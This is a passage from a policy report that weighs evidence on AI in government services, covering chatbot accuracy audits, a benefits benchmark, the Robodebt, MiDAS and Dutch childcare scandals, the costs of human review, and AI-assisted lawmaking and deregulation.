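The agency's own reviewers also rated calls more generously than the auditors did. In a sample of calls about individual taxes, the reviewers had rated 87% as accurate and complete, while the auditors found 84% accurate but only 74% complete. For business taxes, the agency's figure was 100%, and the auditors found 90% accurate and 50% complete. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while call length and keeping to schedule made up 45%. If the agency judged an AI assistant by the same scores, it would mainly learn whether calls had become shorter.

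The Canada Revenue Agency receives 25 to 32 million calls a year from about 16 to 17 million people, or one and a half to two calls each, according to its briefing notes in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). Some people have several questions, but others call again because nobody answered the first time. A chatbot could reduce the number of calls by solving people's problems or by making them give up, so an office that counts calls also needs to ask a sample of users whether they got what they needed.

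These waits are one part of administrative burden. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Jo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the burden into learning costs (finding out what the rules are), compliance costs (the time and money needed to meet them) and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. The paper cites research in which about half of the people eligible for SNAP food assistance wrongly believed that they weren't. Such people never appear in an office's error rate. If an AI system saves ten minutes of staff time by asking each claimant for a document that takes half an hour to find, the office records a saving even though the public loses more time than the staff gain.

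Jo and colleagues also interviewed ten SNAP applicants, who tried a chatbot that answers questions about the programme. Some expected to feel less judged by a machine than by a caseworker, but the chatbot raised a new worry about whether to trust its answers. The interviewees came from an online forum and rated their digital skills highly, so the study provides little evidence about people who struggle with computers.

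### Treating like cases alike

Consistency matters most when there isn't enough help for everyone. In many American cities, homeless people answer a questionnaire, and a points system ranks them by vulnerability. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, used the answers of 1,584 households in St. Louis to test whether language models could do the ranking. A model compared households two at a time, and an algorithm combined its choices into a full ranking. The researchers ran the process twice with each of two models.

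The correlation between the two runs' rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order, so a family near the top in one run could easily have been near the bottom in the other. The models' rankings also had almost no relationship to the official scores. That result is harder to interpret, because critics consider the official scores biased and too simple, and for families and young people the scores hardly predicted whom caseworkers helped.

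The low correlations are weak evidence about current models, because the two models tested were small ones from 2024, used so that the confidential data could stay on the researchers' own computers. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, larger models usually repeated their choice when asked again about the same pair. But from one pair to the next, they switched between favouring the household at greater risk and the one more likely to stay housed, as untrained people given the same pairs had done. An agency can measure the same correlations for any system at little cost. It should also give some files to two officials independently, since they may disagree too.

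### Chatbots and the staff they stand in for

The Canadian auditors tested the tax agency's chatbot, Charlie, with six questions. It answered two correctly, while other AI tools available to the public got five right. Charlie was a rule-based system that did not generate its own answers, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). Six questions are too few to measure accuracy, because a chatbot that is right 60% of the time would get two or fewer right in almost one in five such tests.

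The auditors tested the agency's staff much more thoroughly, making 167 calls to ask general questions. The answers were accurate 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. The agency objected that the sample was small and that its own reviews showed 94% accuracy. In recorded calls from the public, the auditors found that staff correctly answered 93% of individual-tax questions about the caller's own account, but only half of general individual-tax questions.

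Charlie could answer only general questions, so the fair comparison is with the staff's record on those. Even a mediocre chatbot might improve on that record. In November 2025 the agency released a generative version of Charlie that had been about 90% accurate in the agency's own pre-release tests, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). By then Charlie had cost more than 18 million Canadian dollars. An outside test that put the same questions to the new version and the staff would show whether the money had bought better answers.

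New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023. Journalists found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026). Then-mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online (Associated Press, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024).

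The MyCity chatbot was still unreliable nearly two years later. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) describes auditors asking about business waste and being told that the chatbot had no information, then getting a detailed answer when they asked again. The chatbot also failed to answer a question about summer camps in slightly broken English until the auditors corrected the word order. People who speak English as a second language would therefore have received worse service, and an average accuracy rate would hide this.

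The city claimed over 95% accuracy, based on the number of prompts it recorded. The Comptroller divided by the number of questions users asked instead, and got a rate between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also disagreed about user ratings. Over two months, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The city reported negative feedback on around 2% of all answers, while the Comptroller reported that 71% of ratings were negative. The city treated every unrated answer as satisfactory, and the Comptroller counted only the 3% of answers that users rated. Expert checks on a random sample of answers would have been more useful than either figure.

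The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and the city had removed it by 4 February 2026. The Comptroller's audit did not compare the chatbot with city staff, so it doesn't show whether business owners would have got better answers by telephone.

### A benchmark for benefits questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) covers SNAP questions from every American state. Each question has a list of about seven points that a good answer should contain, and SNAP experts checked these lists. One AI model plays the claimant, and another marks the answers. A system's score is the percentage of points its answers cover, so a score of 77% doesn't mean that 77% of its answers are fully correct.

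In June 2026 the best model scored 68.1%. By 12 October a newer one, Claude Opus 5, had reached 76.9%. Being able to ask follow-up questions made the biggest difference. Models averaged 28% when they had to answer at once without searching the web, 33% with web search, 53% when they could question the claimant, and 58% with both. A chatbot that replies only once to each enquiry may therefore perform far below the model's published score.

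Vals AI concludes that general-purpose models aren't yet reliable enough to answer SNAP questions unsupervised. Models did worst on questions about local office procedures, recent changes in the law and several rules combined. But the AI that marked the answers agreed with experts on only 81% of a sample of points, and it was more often too strict than too lenient. The results also include no score for caseworkers, and scores from the Los Angeles trial aren't comparable because its questions were multiple-choice.

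The benchmark also reports cost and time. Claude Opus 5 costs $3.95 per question, while MiMo V2.6 Pro scores 68.9% for 8 cents. The extra $3.87 buys about half a point more per answer, so it is worth paying if each missing point causes more than about $8 of harm or extra work. Both models take at least half an hour per question, which is too slow for someone waiting in a chat window. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 65.3% and takes just over three minutes.

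In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. They found no benchmark that met all their criteria, which include realistic public-sector tasks and measures of both cost and fairness.

### Trading accuracy for speed

A faster system may be worth having even if it makes more mistakes, because people waiting for benefits may be unable to pay their rent. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, measured how people weigh speed against accuracy. In 2022 they asked 987 Americans to compare a public servant who takes eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5 to 30 percentage points more claims. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant)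 to 100 (definitely the AI). A second experiment, with 1,462 people in Britain, used a four-week wait.

On average, cutting the wait by one week made up for a loss of 2.4 points of accuracy in the United States and 5 points in Britain. The difference may arise because one week is an eighth of the American wait but a quarter of the British one. In both countries, cutting the wait by 1% was worth about 0.2 points of accuracy. The rate was the same in a third experiment, which appears in the published version, *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*.

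This rate doesn't mean people would accept such a system. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, British participants slightly preferred the public servant. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody risked losing a real benefit.

Benefit claimants were more reluctant to use AI than other people, by about 6 points out of 100 in both countries. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be to use it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. The differences are modest, and a survey of the general public would miss them because only about a fifth of the American sample were claimants.

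Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for faster decisions. If 100,000 eligible people apply, losing 2.4 percentage points of accuracy means wrongly refusing 2,400 more of them so that the others get an answer a week sooner. That is about 40 people with a faster answer for each person who loses the benefit, at least until an appeal succeeds. An average preference can't settle whether this is fair, because the gains and losses fall on different people. The law also entitles eligible people to the benefit, however many others would like a faster answer.

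Every office accepts some errors when it decides how long staff may spend on a case. With AI, a supplier or a technical team may make the same choice by adjusting a setting, without anyone else noticing. Dong and colleagues recommend consulting claimants directly rather than having others guess their views. Claimants shouldn't decide alone, since taxpayers bear the cost of false approvals. It is probably best for ministers or legislators to hear from claimants separately and then set a public limit on false refusals, and for the office to check a random sample of refusals to see whether it stays within that limit.

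The office can often avoid much of the trade-off by letting the system approve clear cases at once and sending every possible refusal to an official. Most eligible people would then get their money sooner, and the main risk would be false approvals, which the office can limit by checking a sample.

### Gains that savings figures leave out

AI can improve a service without saving staff time. Chatbot suggestions made the Los Angeles caseworkers much more accurate but no faster, so measuring only hours saved would have missed the benefit.

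Round-the-clock help can be very valuable to the public. Canadians now wait 31 minutes on the phone to ask their tax agency a question. If a chatbot correctly answered a million of those questions a year, it would save callers more than 500,000 hours, none of which would appear in the agency's budget. According to Vals AI, callers to American state benefit offices routinely wait more than an hour, and many of them can't make a long call during working hours.

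A language model can also reply in languages that nobody in the office speaks. For someone who would otherwise need a relative to interpret, this may matter more than any gain in speed. But a model that answers well in English may answer badly in Vietnamese or Somali, so an office should have fluent speakers check a sample of replies in each language before it counts this as a benefit.

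## The cost of keeping automated decisions accountable

When an office makes a wrong decision, someone has to find the mistake, explain it, hear the appeal and compensate for the damage. If an automated system repeats one mistake in thousands of cases, this work can cost more than the system was meant to save. Governments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands learned this from automated checks on benefit claimants, after inquiries and lawsuits exposed costs that the original plans had left out.

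### Robodebt

Australia pays income support by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only annual figures. When its records suggested that someone had under-reported their income, staff at the Department of Human Services asked the person or the employer for details. This was slow. The department received about 260,000 such cases for the 2013-14 tax year but had enough staff to review only about 30,000 a year.

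The scheme later known as Robodebt skipped this step. It spread each person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person received a demand for repayment unless they could prove that they had reported correctly.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

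The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the proposal from January 2015. Officials expected 866,857 automated reviews to save A$1.2 billion gross, or about A$1,400 each. Their analysis had found that averaging increased debts by 13%, so part of any forecast based on averaging came from the method rather than from what recipients had done.

In November 2014, policy advisers at the Department of Social Services had warned that the method did "not accord with legislation" and that they couldn't see how anyone could defend such debts in court. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 disclosed neither the averaging nor the legal problem, according to a finding by a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption investigators found that one senior official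 had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing the proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. They found no corrupt conduct by the other four people they investigated.

The Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and it continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that it was unlawful. By then it had raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after they were pursued under the scheme.

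The inquiry's estimate of the cost appears in the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. A larger settlement followed three years later, which Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Gross savings forecast in January 2015 | 1,200 |
| Savings achieved, as estimated in 2023 | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
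| Net cost, as estimated in 2023 | 565 |
| Settlement of June 2026, with legal and administrative costs | up to 549 |
| Net cost including that settlement | up to 1,114 |

The scheme therefore lost almost as much as officials had expected it to save. Refunds don't belong in this table, as long as nobody has counted the same money as a saving. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* lists A$1.2 billion in "debt settlement" among the costs, but cancelling a debt that nobody owed only removes a false gain.

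The government paid A$112 million in compensation in 2022, and more than half the recipients got less than A$300. SBS reports that the case reopened because that settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. About 125,000 people will now share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

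### Michigan's fraud system

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), state auditors also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The agency hired private firms to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check eligibility, detect fraud and recover the money.

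From October 2013, MiDAS could find claimants guilty of fraud and punish them without any official looking at the case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the system flagged a discrepancy in a claimant's records, sent a questionnaire, applied a fixed set of rules to the answers and issued a finding of fraud. It then collected the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages. The rules treated claimants as guilty of fraud if they didn't return the questionnaire or if they ticked certain answers, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). MiDAS also searched claims going back to 2007, and people who had long since found work may never have seen the questions.

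Accounts differ on which MiDAS fraud findings had an 85% error rate. Testimony to the Maryland General Assembly applies the rate to the 40,195 findings MiDAS made alone, which is about 34,000 false accusations. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applies it to all 62,784 cases, which would mean about 53,000. The Maryland version is more plausible, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that staff were upholding just over half of the cases they had reviewed that year.

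The state refunded $20.8 million and paid a further $20 million to settle a lawsuit over property it had seized without due process (fair notice and a chance to respond). Together these come close to the price of MiDAS itself, $47 million or $52 million depending on the source. The contractors paid four claimants $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. None of these figures includes the time staff spent re-examining tens of thousands of cases. In 2022 the state's unemployment agency chose a replacement system costing more than $78 million over ten years (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2022), but only part of that should be counted here, since an ageing system would have needed replacing anyway.

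### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare. After a benefit fraud became a national scandal in 2013, ministers promised to stop such fraud and recover the money. Officials enforced the rules so strictly that a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the statistical model that helped officials choose whom to check. The model gave each application a risk score, and applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores.

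The model affected who came under suspicion, but much of the harm came from the all-or-nothing reclaims, which the courts upheld until 2019. Parents lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Repairing the damage now takes a large public programme. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of answers to the Dutch lower house, the responsible minister put spending up to the end of 2025 at €6.9 billion and the expected total at no more than €11.6 billion. By then the government had recognised 43,753 people as victims, so the total is at most about €265,000 per victim. After a full assessment, a parent receives an average of €40,400. The rest goes on further damages, payments to children and former partners, debts, practical support and administration.

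Administration takes about a quarter of the €4.3 billion budgeted from 2026 onward. The agency grew from 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 four years later. Its quick first check also wrongly rejected a third of the people it later recognised as victims. Courts set it a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), the national auditors' annual report on the finance ministry, points out that this repair work needs many staff while the ministry must still collect taxes and pay benefits every day.

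### What carries over to current AI

None of these systems resembled a current language model. Robodebt relied on simple division, the Dutch used an older kind of statistical model, and the judge in the Michigan case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". So their error rates don't show how often a modern system would be wrong.

The managers' decisions about the software are more relevant. In both Australia and Michigan, managers removed the step in which someone established the facts, and left the public to disprove the result. They presumed that people who didn't reply owed money. An office with much better AI could make the same choices. It could also use AI to avoid them, because a language model can read payslips and work out fortnightly earnings, the task that Australian officials found too slow.

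Mistakes by a language model may be harder to undo than mistakes by a fixed formula. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied the same wrong method to everyone, so the government could cancel every debt that relied on it. If a language model misreads only some letters, the government would have to reopen the files to find out which people were harmed.

### Pricing each cost

Per Capita's *Checking for MistAIkes, the hidden negative externalities in the AI productivity debate* (2025), a literature review by an Australian think tank, argues that claims about AI and productivity often ignore costs such as privacy breaches and unclear liability. It deliberately collected evidence against such claims, so it can't show how common the omission is. But an office can estimate most of these costs before it buys a system:

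| Cost | How to estimate it per year |
|---|---|
| Records and explanations | Requests for reasons or files × staff time for each |
| Human review | Decisions reviewed × staff time for each |
| Appeals | Additional appeals × cost of each |
| External audit | Auditors' fees + staff time spent answering them |
| Security and incidents | Chance of a breach × cost of responding |
| Redress | Expected claims × average payment, plus the chance of a large failure × its cost |
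| Supplier dependence | Cost of leaving the supplier ÷ years of the contract |
| Keeping manual skills | Cases still decided by hand × extra cost of each |

These costs belong under A in the net-gain formula unless another term already covers them. For example, the invented benefits office included routine checking in its staff cost per claim (c1), so it shouldn't count that work again as human review.

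Records take the least work if the office saves them when it makes the decision. Dutch staff had to assemble families' files years later and black out other people's details. Some files were over a thousand pages long, and in 2025 each file took an average of 91 days. Some offices are now making decisions with no record. Council staff in England put sensitive case notes into ChatGPT without permission, according to people Lyu and colleagues interviewed.

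Appeals are expensive, but an office can also learn from them that something is wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases while Robodebt continued, so the government paid for the appeals without learning from them. The Royal Commission recommended a system for bringing important rulings to senior officials, and the cost of appeals should include the cost of someone to do that.

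Outside oversight is cheap compared with a failure. The Australian government gave the Ombudsman's office A$2.3 million over four years, according to The New Daily (2025). The Royal Commission's budget, about A$30 million according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), would have paid for 50 years of extra oversight at that rate. But money alone would not have helped in 2017, when officials withheld information from the Ombudsman, so the Royal Commission also recommended a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. The government set aside A$22.1 million over four years, and A$4.8 million a year after that, to carry out all the Commission's recommendations, according to Dreyfus in *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*.

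Data breaches can affect far more people than wrong decisions do. Bridge Michigan reports that a fault in MiDAS may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of nearly 1.9 million workers. If a breach would cost the invented office £5 for each of its 100,000 claimants, and the chance of one is 2% a year, the office should budget £10,000 a year.

Dependence on a supplier rarely costs anything in the first year. Suppose the office in this example would have to spend £300,000 to move its data, retrain staff and test another product. Over a five-year contract, that is £60,000 a year. The supplier could raise its annual price by nearly that much before switching became worthwhile, which would wipe out almost all of the office's £60,000 net gain.

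British public bodies have reason to worry about depending on their suppliers. Lyu and colleagues cite figures showing that Microsoft has won over £1 billion in contracts since 2018, nearly three times as much as the next supplier, Palantir. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors" when they ask for changes. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end Palantir's health data contract, reportedly worth £330 million over seven years. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reports that the MPs wanted the American firm's system replaced by one built in-house or bought from a British supplier. A break clause is useful only if such a replacement exists, so the cost of a system includes the cost of keeping a replacement available.

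Staff who never decide cases themselves will eventually be unable to take over when the system fails, or to recognise when it is wrong. To keep staff in practice, the invented office could have them decide 5% of its claims without the AI. Each of these claims costs £6 more than an AI-assisted one, so 5,000 a year would add £30,000. If the office chose them at random, it could also use them as a permanent control group to check whether the AI was still saving time.

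### When human review adds cost but catches little

The usual safeguard is to have an official approve whatever the system proposes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on this and argued that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. They are poor at judging the system's advice, accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones. Green thinks such a rule can do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to a junior official who had little power over it. He proposes that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show evidence that it suits the task and that the form of oversight works, and then submit that case to public review.

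The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers, published in 2026, supports the first part of this argument. When the chatbot was wrong, the caseworkers answered correctly only a fifth to a quarter of the time.

Here is what a catch rate of one in five would mean for an office that reviews 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, at three minutes each and £20 an hour:

| | Reviewer catches 20% of errors | Reviewer catches 80% of errors |
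|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per error caught | £100 | £25 |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 10 |

Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. The weaker reviewer would introduce more errors than they fixed if they wrongly changed just over 1% of the 950 correct decisions.

Answering a quiz is different from reviewing real files, and other evidence is more favourable to human review. In Colorado, adjudicators edited most of the AI's drafts, and quality reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the unedited ones. Staff who re-examined Michigan's fraud cases found thousands of errors. These people knew the job well and had the material to form their own view. By contrast, according to Amnesty International, officials at the Dutch tax authority checked high-scoring applications without knowing why the model had scored them highly.

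An office can test its reviewers by adding some deliberately wrong decisions to their work and counting how many they correct, provided it removes these test cases before anyone receives a letter. If reviewers catch few of the errors, the office might spend the same money on investigating fewer cases properly. In the example, 50 hours would be enough for 100 half-hour investigations, which the office could reserve for refusals and demands for money.

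### Human offices have these costs too

Officials working without AI also lose files, face appeals and pay compensation, so only any added cost should count against a new system. Suppose an office handled 1,000 appeals a year before adopting AI and now handles 1,200, at £200 each in both cases. The accountability cost of AI is then the £40,000 for the extra 200 appeals, not the full £240,000.

Appeals can even cost less after an office adopts AI. If the system records which documents and rules it used in each case, an appeals officer may need less time to check a decision. At £150 each, 1,200 appeals would cost £180,000, £20,000 less than before the office had AI. The agency compensating Dutch parents now logs the results of its own algorithms, checks samples and publishes its most important algorithms in a national register. A language model's explanation of a decision is a weaker record,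 because it can be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached the answer. The office should also store the documents, the instructions and the version of the model, so that someone can test the decision again.

A more serious objection to the three cases is that inquiries investigate disasters, so they show how much a failure can cost but not how often systems fail. Many automated systems have probably paid benefits correctly for years without attracting attention. But the absence of an inquiry doesn't prove that a system works, since Robodebt ran for four years and passed an official investigation.

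An office that doesn't know its failure rate can calculate how high the rate would have to be to change the decision. If a large failure would cost the invented office £50 million, a yearly chance of 0.12% is enough to cancel its £60,000 net gain. That is about one failure every eight years among a hundred such offices. Nobody can show that the true risk is below such a small number, so managers would do better to limit the size of a possible failure. For example, they could start with a small group of claimants and collect no money until the appeal period has passed.

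### Duties that an office cannot trade away

Adding up costs this way doesn't work for some safeguards, because the law requires them even when they cost more than they save. Australian law required officials to assess income by the fortnight. The forecast saving of A$1.2 billion depended on not doing so, and should have been counted as zero however efficient the software was. Michigan likewise had no right to take people's wages without fair notice, even if doing so had paid for the whole system.

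Giving reasons for a decision is also a duty of this kind. A person who doesn't know why an office refused them can't tell whether to appeal, and an appeal body can't judge a decision that nobody can explain. Time saved on other people's claims doesn't compensate someone who unfairly lost a benefit. An office should therefore rule out any system that would keep it from meeting these duties before it compares the costs of the rest.

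Every duty uses staff time that could go to other claimants, but legislators weigh such costs when they write the law, and they can change a rule they decide is too expensive. An office may not make that choice itself by leaving the rule out of the software. Australian officials recognised in early 2015 that income averaging might need new legislation, and asking parliament for it would have forced ministers to defend the method in public.

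An office can still compare different ways of meeting a duty. If it must give reasons, for example, it can test whether a short letter works as well as a long one, or whether a telephone call prevents more appeals than either. A system that gives no usable reasons can still approve clear cases, as long as officials decide and explain every refusal.

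## Claims about faster lawmaking and rule-writing

Governments have also begun to use AI to write the rules their offices apply and to choose old rules to repeal. They usually describe the benefit in days saved or words removed, which are much easier to measure than the quality of the laws.

### What a legislature produces

A good law or regulation solves the problem it was meant to solve, and its benefits justify the burdens it imposes. People can understand its wording, and courts will uphold it. In a democracy, the people it affects should also have had a chance to object before it took effect.

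The usual measures, such as the number of bills passed, the length of the legal code and the time taken to finish a law, don't measure the quality of the laws. A parliament can triple the number of bills it passes by splitting each one into three. Removing a rule shortens the code whether the rule was useful or pointless, and a law finished two months early may need corrections a year later.

The people affected by a rule also spend far more total time on it than the officials who write it. If AI saves officials 200 hours on a regulation but 500 firms each need an extra half hour to understand it, the firms lose 250 hours.

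### Faster drafting

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a new Regulatory Intelligence Office would use AI to help write and update its laws. Schneier, in *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, quotes the aim to "accelerate the issuance of legislation by up to 70%". Taken literally, this could shorten a 100-day process to 59 days (100 ÷ 1.7). Telecom Review describes a cut of up to 70% in the time for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, which could shorten the same process to 30 days. The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) reports that officials expect the system to "automate 70% of lawmaking", which is a claim about who does the work.

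All three versions are forecasts, and no measured result appears to be public. According to Pinsent Masons, a later government white paper puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) explains that the plan also includes a database that uses court judgments and other records to track how laws affect society. If the government published those records, outsiders could judge whether the laws had improved.

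In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and added, "We want good enough." At a demonstration the month before, Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal for a new rule, but one employee recalled that the text of the rule was missing.

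Those 20 minutes cover only the writing. Employees told ProPublica that rulemaking requires knowledge of the subject, existing law and past court cases, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits or deaths. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff in a year, including over 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch mistakes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published it.

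In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about who pays to replace stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Members can judge a text that short regardless of who wrote it, but their votes don't show whether anyone had checked the draft against existing law.

### Cutting old rules

In 2020, Ohio began using RegExplorer, a tool made by the consultancy Deloitte. According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), the office of Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted credited AI with helping to remove 2.2 million words by the end of 2023. Some of the targeted text was obsolete, such as references to telegraphs and cassette tapes (Statehouse News Bureau's *Artificial intelligence axing outdated terms in Ohio regulatory code* (2024)). The Ohio Star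 reports that one proposal covered 240 lottery rules for games no longer played. Removing such text makes the code easier to search but saves businesses little, because nobody was spending money to comply with it.

Husted said that proposal would eliminate a third of the code and remove 2.3 million words. But 2.3 million is about 13% of the 17.4 million words he told Axios the code contained, so the "third" must refer to something other than words.

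Virginia published much more detail. The *End of Administration Report* (2026) from the state's Office of Regulatory Management says that agencies "streamlined" 35.7% of Virginia's 335,511 regulatory requirements, and that the changes save residents over $1.4 billion a year. The office considered page counts crude, so it counted individual requirements, identified by the words "must" or "shall", and gave partial credit for weakening one. When a licensing board cut cosmetologists' required training from 1,500 hours to 1,000, it got a third of the credit it would have received for abolishing the requirement.

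Partial credit had a large effect on the total. The housing department was responsible for nearly half of all requirements and judged 98.5% of its own to be critical to health, safety and welfare. It claimed a 25.7% reduction without removing that share of them. To get this figure, it divided $24,102, its estimate of how much Virginia's building code lowers the price of a typical new house, by $93,870, an estimate of what all regulation adds to the price of a new American home. At that rate, the department gets credit for cutting about 41,000 of its 161,262 requirements, over a third of the 119,784 that the state reported cutting.

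The $24,102 comes from comparing Virginia's code with an unamended national model code, not with Virginia's previous code, so it may include savings that residents already had. More than half of it comes from not requiring fire sprinklers in houses or fire protection under floors. The department counted only construction costs, so it left out any additional fire damage and the higher heating bills from thinner insulation.

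AI can have contributed only a small part of Virginia's cuts to its requirements. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* (2025) reports that agencies had already cut 89,000 requirements when Governor Glenn Youngkin announced the AI review in July 2025. The state had a three-month, $150,000 contract with Vulcan Technologies. About 31,000 more cuts followed by January, including any that agencies would have made without AI. Virginia also halved the length of its guidance documents, but almost entirely by dropping whole documents. The AI tool suggested ways to shorten most of the rest, but many agencies ran out of time to act on the suggestions.

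Abigail Spanberger, Youngkin's successor as Governor of Virginia, cancelled the AI review and the counting rules from July 2026 in her order *Development and Review of State Agency Regulations* (2026). Nobody appears to have measured the review's effects before then.

Bull, the former head of Virginia's programme, makes a good case for such reviews in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*. He argues that agencies rarely go back to old rules because each analysis takes so long. Virginia's tool produced a rough estimate of a rule's costs and benefits in about 20 seconds and a fuller one in 15 to 20 minutes, so officials could concentrate on the rules that looked worst. If the rules would otherwise not be reviewed at all, the benefit should be measured by the number of bad rules that officials find and fix, not by hours saved. But when the tool can't find a source for a number, it supplies a guess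 and labels it as one. An agency could check the tool by having economists analyse a random sample of rules from scratch, including some that it rated as harmless.

DOGE aimed to have an AI tool examine about 200,000 federal regulations and to have the government eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which cites the Washington Post. The tool had made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, but a housing department employee said it had made several errors. DOGE's savings totals also contained large errors.

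According to documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, housing department staff were told to treat elimination as "the default case" and to explain any disagreement in a spreadsheet. Agreeing took less work than objecting, so a high rate of agreement would have been poor evidence that the tool was right.

According to the same documents, AI would cut the review of over 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. But 36 hours allows at most about 1.3 seconds per comment, so it can't be the time people take to read them. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks.

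The deadline has passed. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 646 deregulatory actions, 218 of which changed the federal code. A single action can remove many rules, so these numbers don't show how close the government came to removing 100,000. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) reports that, by 18 March 2026, at least 17 of the administration's actions were expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more, and most of the others were minor. FedScoop's source could not tell whether any housing rule had changed because of the tool.

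### How Consult sorts public responses

The best measurements come from a narrower task. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for departments, developed a tool called Consult to sort the written answers. DSIT's *Consult*, the science department's public record of the tool, describes how it creates its themes. The whole process has five steps:

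1. A language model reads all the answers to a question and proposes themes.
2. The software merges similar themes and rewords them neutrally, so that supporters and opponents of a proposal can share a theme.
3. Officials add, merge or remove themes.
4. The model assigns themes to each answer.
5. Officials check some or all of the assignments, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

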